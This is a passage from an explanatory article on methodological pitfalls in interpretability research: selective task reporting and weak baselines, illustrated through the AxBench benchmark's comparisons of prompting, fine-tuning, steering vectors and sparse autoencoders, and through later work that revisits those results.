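# Selective task reporting and weak baselines in interpretability method papers

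## What an interpretability method paper claims and how the claim can be inflated

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained models work internally. Much of the research on language models develops methods for finding where a model represents a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in code, and for using that knowledge. To persuade readers that a new method is worth having, researchers usually report that it detects a concept more accurately, or controls a model's output better, than older methods.

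Such a comparison can easily make the new method look better than it is. The authors may publish only the tasks on which it did well, or they may compare it with a weak baseline that a careful user would never have picked. Weak baselines are a real danger in interpretability because the best alternative can be very simple. For example, a user who wants a chatbot to talk about bridges can just ask it to. Heyman and Vandeputte note in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) that methods that edit a model's internals still often do worse than a written instruction. For the same reason, Wu, Arora and colleagues included plain prompting alongside the interpretability methods in their benchmark, *AXBENCH* (2025).

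### Activations, and two things to do with them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, each activation has 12,288 numbers. A person can learn very little from any one of these numbers, so most methods look for directions instead. They assume that a concept corresponds to the direction of some vector w, and that the dot product w·h, a single number, measures how strongly an activation h expresses the concept.

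Concept detection means deciding whether a text expresses a given concept, usually from the activations the text produces, such as flagging every log entry that contains an error message. Steering means changing the model's output towards a chosen concept, such as getting it to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a pancake recipe. Some authors use "steering" only for edits to activations. A broader definition that includes fine-tuning and prompting is better for comparisons, because a user who wants the bridge in the recipe doesn't care how it got there.

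Detection tasks have right answers, and performance is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a method gives two texts about the bridge scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two texts about other things 0.7 and 0.2. The text about the bridge scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off score, which helps when comparing methods that score on different scales.

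Steering outputs can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers often have a language model grade them. This LLM judge might, for instance, score from 0 to 2 how well the recipe incorporates the bridge.

### Methods that work on activations

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract two averages. Collect activations from texts that express the concept and from texts that do not, and compute

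w = (1/n₊) Σ h₊ − (1/n₋) Σ h₋

where h₊ runs over the n₊ activations with the concept and h₋ over the n₋ without it. The result is the difference-in-means vector, or DiffMean in AxBench. With activations of only two numbers, let the positives be (3, 1) and (5, 1) and the negatives (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so w is (3, −1). A new activation (4, 0) then scores 12 on the dot product, while (1, 2) scores 1, and the first is the likelier to carry the concept. The same vector serves for steering: replace h with h + αw while the model writes, where α sets the strength. Too large an α spoils the text.

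A linear probe also yields a direction, but one learned through training. The probe turns w·h into a probability, and an optimiser adjusts w to fit the probabilities to the labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on questions like whether a named athlete plays basketball, where "Jimmy Butler" is a positive example and "Steve Balboni" a negative one.

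Both methods need someone to name the concept and supply labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither for its training. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, an approach that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied to language models. It has two halves:

encoder: z = σ(Eh + c)

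decoder: ĥ = Dz + d

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix E, adds a constant vector c and applies a function σ that sets low values to zero. What remains is z, a long list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a latent, and each latent owns one column of the matrix D, its direction in activation space. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, weighted by their values, plus a constant d. Training pushes ĥ towards h and penalises active latents:

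loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (penalty on the non-zero entries of z)

A larger λ makes the lists sparser but the reconstruction worse. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smallest model in their collection, with a target of 80 or 160 active latents at a time.

At this point the latents are only numbered, so a second language model usually labels each one with a short description based on texts that activated it. One label in the lists that Wu and colleagues reused for AxBench is "terms related to programming errors and error handling". A user can then detect the labelled concept by reading the latent's value, and steer towards it by adding the latent's direction to the activations. But the label may be wrong. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders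 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat it as a hypothesis, and consider it weakly supported if it is based only on selected texts that activate the latent. So an SAE can do badly on a concept because its dictionary has no good latent for it, or because the person running the test picked the wrong latent.

### The simple alternatives

Prompting is the easiest way to steer a model. The user adds an instruction before the request, such as "Work the Golden Gate Bridge into every answer", without changing the model itself.

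Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the wanted behaviour, say a hundred answers that mention the bridge. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which requires a lot of computing resources for a large model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual way to reduce this requirement. In the version that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), a weight matrix W₀ stays frozen and the model computes with W₀ + BA instead, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Training updates only B and A. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix and a rank of 4 (the width of B), there are 98,304 trainable numbers instead of about 151 million. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, and the file they had to save for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

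Any of these can serve as a baseline, which is an existing or simple method that a new method must beat for its result to count as an advance. For example, a linear probe is itself an interpretability method, but it is also the obvious baseline for anyone who proposes to detect concepts with an SAE.

A weak baseline is less capable, less tuned or less well informed than an easily available alternative. For example, a five-word prompt is a weak baseline if a paragraph with two examples would have been just as easy to use. A good method with poor settings is also a weak baseline, and Boulesteix (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, warns that such competitors will inevitably make a new method look better than it is. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask that methods compared with SAEs get the same labels and tuning budget.

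The other half of a comparison is its task suite, which is all the tasks or datasets on which the researchers tested the method or could have tested it. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 datasets for their probes. Selective task reporting means publishing results for only part of the suite, chosen, knowingly or not, because the method did well there.

### How much of a reported gain is inflation

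A little arithmetic puts both problems on one scale. For each task, let m be the new method's score, b the score of the baseline in the paper, and b* the score that the best simple alternative would reach with equal effort. Let T be the whole suite and S the tasks that the authors report. The paper then shows

reported gain = mean over S of (m − b)

while the number a user would want is

fair gain = mean over T of (m − b*)

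Add and subtract the mean over T of (m − b), and the gap between them falls into two parts:

reported gain − fair gain = selection term + baseline term

selection term = [mean over S of (m − b)] − [mean over T of (m − b)]

baseline term = mean over T of (b* − b)

This is an identity, so it holds for any scores. In an invented example with four tasks, the authors report tasks 1 and 2.

| Task | Method m | Reported baseline b | Strong baseline b* | m − b | m − b* |
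|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reported) | 70 | 60 | 68 | +10 | +2 |
| 2 (reported) | 72 | 64 | 70 | +8 | +2 |
| 3 | 60 | 62 | 66 | −2 | −6 |
| 4 | 58 | 62 | 64 | −4 | −6 |
| Mean of all four | 65 | 62 | 67 | +3 | −2 |

The published gain is +9, the average of 10 and 8. The fair gain is −2, so over the whole suite a user would do better with the simple alternative. Selection accounts for 6 of the 11 points between the two figures, because the same comparison on all four tasks gives a gain of 3 instead of 9. The weak baseline accounts for the other 5, the difference between its score of 62 and the simple alternative's 67.

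Correcting only one fault would still have made a losing method appear to win. If the authors had published all four tasks but kept their baseline, they would have reported +3. If they had used the strong baseline but published only tasks 1 and 2, they would have reported +2.

The split into 6 and 5 points depends on a convention. If the baseline's weakness is measured only on the reported tasks, it averages 7 points, and selection accounts for the remaining 4 of the same 11-point total. The two splits differ because the reported baseline is weakest on the tasks that the paper includes. One would expect this in practice, since a method is more likely to look successful on a task where the baseline is weak.

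Which tasks belong in T depends on the claim. If the authors say in advance that their method is meant for tasks like 1 and 2, and give a reason that does not refer to the results, then T contains only those two tasks and the selection term is zero. With a strong baseline, they could then truthfully claim a modest gain of 2 points on a stated kind of task. Boulesteix similarly recommends setting criteria for including datasets that reflect the intended use, applying the methods and reporting every result.

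The same scheme covers the choice of score. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a study's design as consisting of the datasets, the competing methods and the evaluation criteria. If authors compute three criteria and report only the most favorable one, each pairing of a task with a criterion can count as a separate entry in T, provided the scores share a scale, and the dropped criteria then count as selection. The baseline term is usually largest when a paper has no baseline, because readers can then compare the method only with doing nothing, that is, with the unsteered model or an AUROC of 0.5.

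A reader of the published paper sees only m and b, and only on S. To learn the rest, somebody has to run the missing tasks and put real effort into the rival method. Until then, readers can't tell the +9 in the example from a +9 that was reported honestly.

None of this requires dishonesty. Authors who drop tasks 3 and 4 may sincerely believe that the labels there are noisy, though they might never have checked the labels if their method had done well on those tasks. Nießl and colleagues think such choices mostly come from honest researchers who interpret ambiguous situations the way they hope to. A baseline can also be weak without any intent to mislead, when researchers spend months tuning their own method but only an afternoon on the baseline, which they know less about how to run. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*,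 examined papers that use machine learning to solve physics equations and found both faults. They blame good intentions combined with bad incentives, since researchers look for problems where their tools help, and journals and employers reward them for finding some.

A conflict of interest affects the sum only through the selection and baseline terms. When people who built a benchmark also enter their own method, their stake can influence which tasks they include (the selection term) and how carefully they set up other methods (the baseline term). Two papers with the same tasks and scores have equally inflated claims, whoever wrote them, but a stake makes large inflation more likely. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* surveyed papers on classification methods and found none that was negative about the method it introduced, which is one reason to want comparisons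 from authors with no stake in any of the methods.

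## How AxBench compared steering methods and what it found

Wu and colleagues presented AxBench at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. At the time, no benchmark allowed direct comparisons between prompting, fine-tuning and methods that work on activations. AxBench tests all of them on steering and concept detection, using the same concepts, training examples and grader. It also fixes the tasks for anyone who later tests a new method. The comparison isn't quite neutral, because Wu and colleagues developed one of the methods, ReFT-r1.

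### Concepts and training examples

The experiments use Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models that Google released in 2024, with roughly 2 and 9 billion weights. Steering vectors and SAEs act on the activations of a single layer. Wu and colleagues tried two layers in each model, layers 10 and 20 in the smaller and layers 20 and 31 in the larger, for a total of four settings.

Each setting has its own 500 concepts, sampled at random from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models. Sampling at random from someone else's list guards well against selective task reporting, since nobody picked the concepts to suit a particular method. It also seems to give SAEs an advantage, because every concept comes with a latent that supposedly matches it. However, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark did not fully capture how well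 SAEs can perform.

An SAE or a prompt can work from the concept's label alone, but most of the other methods need example texts. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, wrote the positive examples. For each concept, it first picked a genre (text, code or mathematics). Wu and colleagues then took instructions of that genre from public datasets, and GPT-4o-mini answered each one in a way that included the concept. For example, if the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction asks for a pancake recipe, the positive example is a pancake recipe that refers to the bridge. Wu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to avoid the words in the concept's description where possible, and to include the concept even if the result made little sense.

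Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them negative. The negatives are ordinary answers to ordinary instructions, generated by Gemma itself rather than GPT-4o-mini. All the concepts in a setting share the same negatives, which saves money. On the project's page, Wu and colleagues say generating the data costs less than a cent per concept.

The test texts for concept detection also include hard negatives, which the training examples lack. A hard negative contains a word related to the concept but uses it in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, it could be a text about a bank that lends money. A detector that has only learned to react to the word "bank" will wrongly detect the concept in this text.

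### How a steered answer gets its score

For each concept, the steered model answers ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to chatbots. GPT-4o-mini then grades every answer from 0 to 2 on three counts: how clearly it expresses the concept (c), how closely it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluently it reads (f). The instruction grade concerns only the topic, so a recipe that would never produce pancakes can still get a 2. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

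score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any grade is 0

Grades of 1, 2 and 2 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, a little below their ordinary average of 1.67. Grades of 0, 2 and 2 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. This penalty is useful because an unsteered model writes fluent, relevant answers that don't mention the concept, and an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

The three grades for each answer can combine into only five scores: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Since the lowest score above zero is 1, a method that averages 0.165 must have scored zero on at least 83.5% of its answers.

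A steering vector also needs a strength, the α in h + αw. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths between 0.2 and 5, chose the one that scored best on five of the ten instructions, and reported its score on the other five. Choosing and scoring on the same instructions would have made the vectors look better than they are, because the best of 14 noisy results is usually partly luck. Prompting has no strength to tune and got one attempt. Testing one vector method in one setting required 70,000 answers (500 concepts × 10 instructions × 14 strengths).

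All these scores depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the same grading prompts and describes how AxBench checked them. Five people each graded 30 steered answers from six methods. Their grades had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini therefore agreed with people only moderately well, about as well as they agreed with one another.

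Random disagreement matters little because each average covers 2,500 answers per setting. Systematic bias is a bigger concern because GPT-4o-mini, the judge, also wrote the positive examples. A method that learns to imitate them could score higher for qualities a human reader wouldn't care about. But that bias would favor the trained methods, and prompting, which involves no training, steered best.

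### Steering results

The table gives averages over the four settings. LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that learns small edits to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. PCA uses the direction in which the positive examples' activations vary most, and LAT does the same with differences between pairs of activations. The bag-of-words classifier uses only how often each word occurs in a text. A dash marks a task with no entry for that method.

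| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Bag of words | – | 0.914 |

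Prompting performed best by a wide margin. Wu and colleagues used a language model to write a separate prompt for each concept, optionally with examples. On 50 concepts with the smaller model, Yang and colleagues compared such tailored prompts with a fixed one-sentence instruction to include the concept. The fixed sentence raised the concept grade by 0.765 and lowered the instruction grade by 0.304, while the tailored prompts raised the concept grade by 0.957 and lowered the instruction grade by only 0.111. A benchmark that used just the fixed sentence would therefore have had a weak prompting baseline.

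The title of the AxBench paper says that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. In steering, prompting and DiffMean did outperform the plain SAE, but LAT, PCA and the linear probe scored below it, though they are among the simplest methods in the benchmark. Many researchers would try the probe first, so a reader who knows only the title could easily replace an SAE with a probe and get worse steering. DiffMean's lead is also modest in absolute terms. Its average score was 0.239, which means that at least three quarters of its answers scored zero.

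The gap between prompting and ReFT-r1 averages 0.351, but it ranges from 0.065 at layer 10 of the smaller model to 0.671 at layer 31 of the larger one. Most of that spread comes from prompting, which scores about 0.7 on the smaller model and about 1.07 on the larger. A more capable model follows instructions better, while the plain SAE doesn't consistently improve with the larger model (0.177 and 0.151 on the smaller, 0.191 and 0.140 on the larger). Prompting also provides a rough measure of how much the choice of concepts matters, because it doesn't act on any particular layer. On the smaller model, it scored 0.698 with the layer-10 concepts and 0.731 with the layer-20 concepts, so differences of 0.03 between settings may have nothing to do with the layer.

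The evidence on fine-tuning is thinner than the summaries suggest. Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and only for 20 concepts. It scored 0.714 at layer 20, while prompting scored 0.731 over all 500 concepts. Their plain-language summary for the conference places full fine-tuning close behind prompting, which is about as much as 20 concepts can support. Its performance on the larger model, where prompting has a wider lead, is unknown. LoRA, which they did run on the larger model, scored 0.602 at layer 20, slightly below the 0.630 of ReFT-r1, which adds a single learned direction at a single layer. The claim that fine-tuning comes second therefore applies to averages, and to LoReFT in particular.

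Wu and colleagues also report win rates, the share of concepts on which a method beats the plain SAE, but the March 2025 preprint gives inconsistent figures. In the text, ReFT-r1 wins on 88.0% of concepts and DiffMean on 61.6%; in the table, the figures are 81.8% and 58.7%. The numbers in the text may be left over from an earlier run. The ranking is the same either way, but the text overstates both methods' win rates against the SAE, by about six points for ReFT-r1, which is Wu and colleagues' own method. The table is safer to cite because it breaks the win rates down by setting.

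### Detection results

The methods rank very differently on detection. DiffMean ranks first, with the linear probe, which was last in the table for steering, almost level with it. Prompting drops to fourth. For detection, prompting means asking a language model to rate how strongly a text expresses the concept, so it doesn't use Gemma's activations.

Why would a direction that recognises a concept so well be so poor at producing it? One plausible reason is that the probe and DiffMean answer different questions. DiffMean points from the average negative activation to the average positive one. A probe looks for whatever separates the two groups most reliably, which can be a small difference if it is a steady one. In the textbook case where both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, and the numbers in an activation vary independently, the probe's weight for each number is proportional to

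difference in means / variance

Suppose the concept raises the first number by 4, with a variance of 16, and the second by 1, with a variance of 0.25. DiffMean is then (4, 1), but the probe's direction is (0.25, 4). The probe's direction sorts texts very well, but steering with it pushes the activation almost entirely along the second number, where texts with the concept differ little from texts without it. Real activations have thousands of numbers that don't vary independently, so this is only a sketch of the mechanism. It does fit the scores, since DiffMean and the probe are 0.002 apart at detection but DiffMean's steering score is more than twice the probe's.

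In the two SAE rows, too, better detection did not bring better steering. The plain version uses the latent whose label gave the concept its name. The other version tests the latents on the labelled training data and keeps the one with the best AUROC. This raises detection from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to DiffMean. So the dictionary usually contained a latent that responded to the concept, but it wasn't the one with the matching label. Steering barely changed, going from 0.165 to 0.157. A latent that reliably activates on text about bridges doesn't necessarily make the model write about bridges, so steering with an SAE requires some other way of choosing the latent.

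The bag-of-words result should worry users of the benchmark most. This classifier has no access to Gemma's activations and ignores word order, yet it reached 0.914, only 0.003 below the better SAE version and 0.028 below DiffMean. It did so even though GPT-4o-mini had instructions to avoid the words in the concept's description. The most likely explanation is that the synthetic texts are easy to tell apart. A writer who has to work bridges into a recipe will use words like "span" and "cable", which rarely appear in ordinary recipes.

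Classifiers can also exploit how the data was generated. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a classifier can raise its score by recognising which model wrote a text. All the positives for a coding concept answer coding instructions, while the shared negatives cover every genre, so recognising code also helps. The hard negatives block the first shortcut, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those as well, but they are only part of the test set. The detection ranking could still be correct, but an AUROC of 0.94 on AxBench is weak evidence of how well a method would detect a concept in text written by people, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the leading methods mean little.

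Wu and colleagues also offer a version of the test with 100 times as many negatives, since most concepts are rare in practice. That ratio doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect how many of the examples a detector flags are correct. If a detector catches 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 5% of the negatives, about 95% of the examples it flags are correct when positives and negatives are equally common. With 100 negatives for every positive, it flags 5 negatives for every 0.9 positives, so only about 15% are correct.

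The preprint is also inconsistent about how a method combines its values for individual tokens into a single score for a text. The description of the benchmark says that the score is the highest value of any token, but the results section refers to the average. These can rank texts differently. Suppose one text of 100 tokens has a value of 5 on a single token and 0 elsewhere, while another has 0.5 on every token. The first text scores higher by the maximum (5 against 0.5) and the second by the average (0.5 against 0.05). Unlike the inconsistency about win rates, this one can't be resolved from the table, so anyone who wants to repeat the detection results has to check the released code to see which rule produced them.

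### What later work on the same concepts changed

AxBench's results date from early 2025 and use models from 2024. Researchers have since tried to beat them, mostly at layer 20 of the two models. Heyman and Vandeputte collected many of the scores in the next table. Several AxBench authors later developed RePS, a method for training steering vectors. HyperSteer is a separate network that takes a concept's description as input and produces a steering vector for it.

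| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean (AxBench) | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 (AxBench) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompting (AxBench) | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS, one vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| One vector trained to imitate prompting | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The method behind the 0.903 near the bottom of the table steers the model as DiffMean does, by adding one fixed vector, times a strength, at layer 20. It differs only in how it obtains the vector. Heyman and Vandeputte gave Gemma the same text with and without a steering prompt, recorded how the prompt changed the activations, and trained the vector to reproduce that change. On the larger model, this nearly tripled DiffMean's score. A single vector can therefore work well in this setting, and simple vectors scored poorly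 in AxBench because the 2025 methods hadn't found a good one. On the smaller model, the same method reached only 0.311, and training the vector directly on the wanted answers worked better (0.504).

A-PSR, the best method in the table, imitates prompting more closely. Heyman and Vandeputte had noticed that a prompt strongly changes the activations of some tokens and barely changes others, so their method adds a vector at every layer and uses each token's activation to set how strongly to add it. It beat AxBench's prompting score on both models, which contradicts the 2025 headline that prompting outperforms all existing methods. The gain comes from higher concept grades, and on the smaller model the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

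HyperSteer's lead over prompting is smaller than it looks on the public leaderboard. In a copy from November 2025, HyperSteer averages 0.917 and prompting 0.894, but HyperSteer's average covers only the two layer-20 settings, while prompting's covers all four. On those two settings, prompting averages 0.903, which reduces the lead from 0.023 to 0.014. The leaderboard openly shows the empty cells, but its ranking still depends partly on which settings each method was tested on.

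The same thing happens lower on the leaderboard. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) raised the SAE score to 0.508 on the larger model by choosing latents for their effect on the output. The leaderboard places this below ReFT-r1's 0.543, which is an average over four settings. On the two settings where both methods have scores, ReFT-r1 averages 0.516, so the two are nearly level.

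*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a steering score of 0.914 for LoRA fine-tuning on 500 AxBench concepts with the smaller model, compared with 0.641 at layer 20 in AxBench. The study tuned LoRA carefully, partly by choosing the learning rate for each concept based on the other 499. The new score is also well above the 0.731 that prompting scored in AxBench, though the two numbers come from different experiments. At least on this model, then, AxBench's LoRA was a weak baseline, and comparing a new method with the old 0.641 understates what LoRA can achieve by about 0.27.

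That study also gives a reason not to tune for the judge's steering score alone. Raising the learning rate of another small adapter tenfold increased its steering score from 0.851 to 0.867, but made its answers overlap less with reference answers. The gain in overlap over the unsteered model fell from 0.090 to 0.064.

Some of prompting's original advantage may come from a mismatch between the training examples and the test. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), which introduced RePS, found that steering scores differ a lot between text, code and mathematics concepts, and suggested that the cause may be the sampling of instructions by genre. A method that learns a coding concept from answers to programming questions is then tested on everyday requests, which were not in its training examples. Prompting is unaffected because it doesn't learn from those examples. If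 this hypothesis is right, AxBench underrates the trained methods on code and mathematics.

The widest check so far suggests the opposite. Yang and colleagues ran 23 methods on both models at layer 20, using AxBench's concepts but new training examples from another language model. Besides the concept grade, they measured eleven side effects, including changes in fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and willingness to answer harmful requests. They converted each into a loss as a share of its scale and averaged the eleven. A-PSR again expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did. On the larger model it raised the concept grade by 1.30 points, with an average loss of 0.12 across the side effects. But no method that works on activations got a higher concept grade than prompting without also doing more damage.

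An average over eleven such different measures is somewhat arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings for each model. In more than 99.8% of the draws with uniform weights, no rival beat prompting on both counts at once. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A-PSR would still be better for a user who wants the concept in every answer and can accept answers that stray from the question.

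All of these follow-ups, including the ones from late 2026, use Gemma 2, so the ranking on current models is unknown. Prompting improved by about half from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion-parameter one, so it is unlikely to have become easier to beat.

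## Whether the sparse autoencoders in AxBench had a fair trial

A benchmark can also be unfair to the methods that lose, if its authors run them with poor settings or faulty inputs. In AxBench, SAEs averaged 0.165 for steering, against 0.894 for prompting. Several groups have since argued that SAEs can do much better, and have suggested possible reasons for the low score.

### Possible handicaps

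The labels on the SAE latents are the most obvious possible source of unfairness. AxBench takes its concepts from these labels, and a wrong label hurts only the SAE. Suppose a latent responds to steel cables but is labelled "bridges". The other methods get a prompt or training texts about bridges, while the SAE has to steer with the cable latent, and the judge still looks for bridges. Wu and colleagues concede that poor labels may have limited the SAEs. Their detection results also suggest this, since SAEs did much better when latents were chosen using labelled data instead of by their labels.

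The SAEs for the smaller Gemma were also mismatched to the model. Google had trained them on the base model, which hasn't learned to follow instructions, but Wu and colleagues applied them to the instruction-tuned version. The larger Gemma doesn't have this problem, so it allows a rough check. If the mismatch did much damage, SAEs should come closer to DiffMean on the larger model, because DiffMean doesn't use an SAE and so isn't affected. But the plain SAE reached 69% of DiffMean's score on both models (0.164 against 0.238 on the smaller, 0.166 against 0.240 on the larger).

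Jørgensen and Hansen point out that AxBench used SAEs in which relatively many latents are active at once, because those were the ones with published labels. Latents in such SAEs may have less specific meanings. But when Jørgensen and Hansen tried both sparser and denser SAEs in their own experiments, steering scores hardly changed.

The remaining possible problem is how AxBench picks latents. Both of its SAE versions choose a latent based on the texts that activate it, one using the latent's label and the other using AUROC. Neither checks how increasing the latent's value changes the output.

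### Choosing latents by what they cause

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed a cheap way to run that check. They start by listing the tokens a latent should promote. To get the list, they multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that Gemma uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores, and keep the 20 tokens that score highest. Then they give Gemma the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without a large boost to the latent. Each time, they find the token on the list that Gemma ranks highest and compute

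P = (1 − r/V) · p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with the boost minus P without it. In practice the bracket hardly matters. At most 100 tokens can have a probability above 0.01, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000, so the output score is roughly the increase in the probability of one expected token.

Two of their examples show how steering differs between latents with low and high output scores. A latent at layer 8 of the smaller model activates strongly on the word "primary", but its output score is only 0.000005. When this latent was strongly boosted, Gemma wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. When this one was boosted to a suitable strength, Gemma continued "She saw" with a description of a girl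 in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues found few latents that both respond to a set of words and promote the same words. The responsive latents are mostly in the first half of the network, and those that drive the output are mostly in the last third. Choosing latents by AUROC favours those that recognise a concept, which usually aren't the ones that produce it. This could explain why AxBench's second SAE version detected concepts much better than the first without steering any better.

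They then tested the output score on AxBench's concepts for the larger model, leaving out latents below a threshold:

| Steering score, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
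| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported it | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but about half of the gain did not come from their filter. Averaged over the two layers, the score was 0.166 in AxBench, 0.340 in their unfiltered rerun, and 0.508 with the strictest filter. They suggest that the rerun scored higher because they sampled different instructions, or because LLM judges are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

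Another likely cause is the order of the arithmetic. AxBench computes a harmonic mean for each answer and then averages these means. Arad and colleagues first average each of the three grades over a concept's answers, then take the harmonic mean. This never lowers the score and often raises it. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both answers 0, for an average of 0. In the other order, the average grades are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, even though neither answer both expresses the concept and follows the instruction. The near tie between filtered SAEs and ReFT-r1 on AxBench's leaderboard is between scores calculated in these two different ways.

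The filter is a more serious problem for the comparison. If a concept's latent falls below the threshold, the filter drops the concept from the average instead of looking for a better latent, while the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 still cover all 500 concepts. Dropping concepts can be legitimate, because the output score doesn't depend on the steering results and a user could compute it in advance, in about six seconds per latent and without labelled texts. But the rival methods then need new scores on the remaining concepts. For a user with a particular concept in mind, the unfiltered scores of 0.293 and 0.387 are the relevant ones.

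### Whether interpretable latents steer better

AxBench's plain SAE version also relies on the assumption that a latent with a clear meaning is good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models to test this, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent from example texts and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench's score on 100 randomly sampled latents from each SAE.

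They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of SAEs where the more interpretable one also steers better, minus the share where it steers worse. Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, which means the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 latents active at a time (τ = 0.54), and disappeared in those with 520 or more. This doesn't mean sparse SAEs steer better, since τ can be high in a group of SAEs that all steer badly. Jørgensen and Hansen contrast this result with their own finding that sparsity hardly matters for steering, but the two are compatible. Each sparsity group has only 15 SAEs and combines all three models, so differences between the models could account for some of the 0.54.

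Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much a boost changes the model's confidence about its next token, in either direction. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over choosing latents by output score. Some of that gain could be luck, because they sorted latents into tiers, tested the tiers for steering and kept the best one for each SAE. They report that the link between interpretability and steering disappeared among latents chosen this way. But their outline of the method describes comparing interpretability with the gain from selection. If that gain is unrelated to interpretability, the more interpretable SAEs may have kept their original small lead in steering.

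The way AxBench chose latents probably put SAEs at a disadvantage. A latent's readable label is a weak guide to how well it steers, and two groups have found better ways to choose latents. But neither group has shown how well SAEs would do if they had to steer towards every concept on AxBench's list.

### New labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen published the most direct reply to AxBench in May 2026. They replaced the automatic labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. A question about baseball might be tagged "baseball" and "mlb" (Major League Baseball). They chose 11 forums, including cooking, law and physics, and fed the posts and other users' comments to Gemma-2-9B.

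For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which each latent was active. A latent "flags" a post if this share is above a threshold, and they used whichever threshold between 0.05 and 0.95 made the latent match a given tag best. The usual measure of such a match is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

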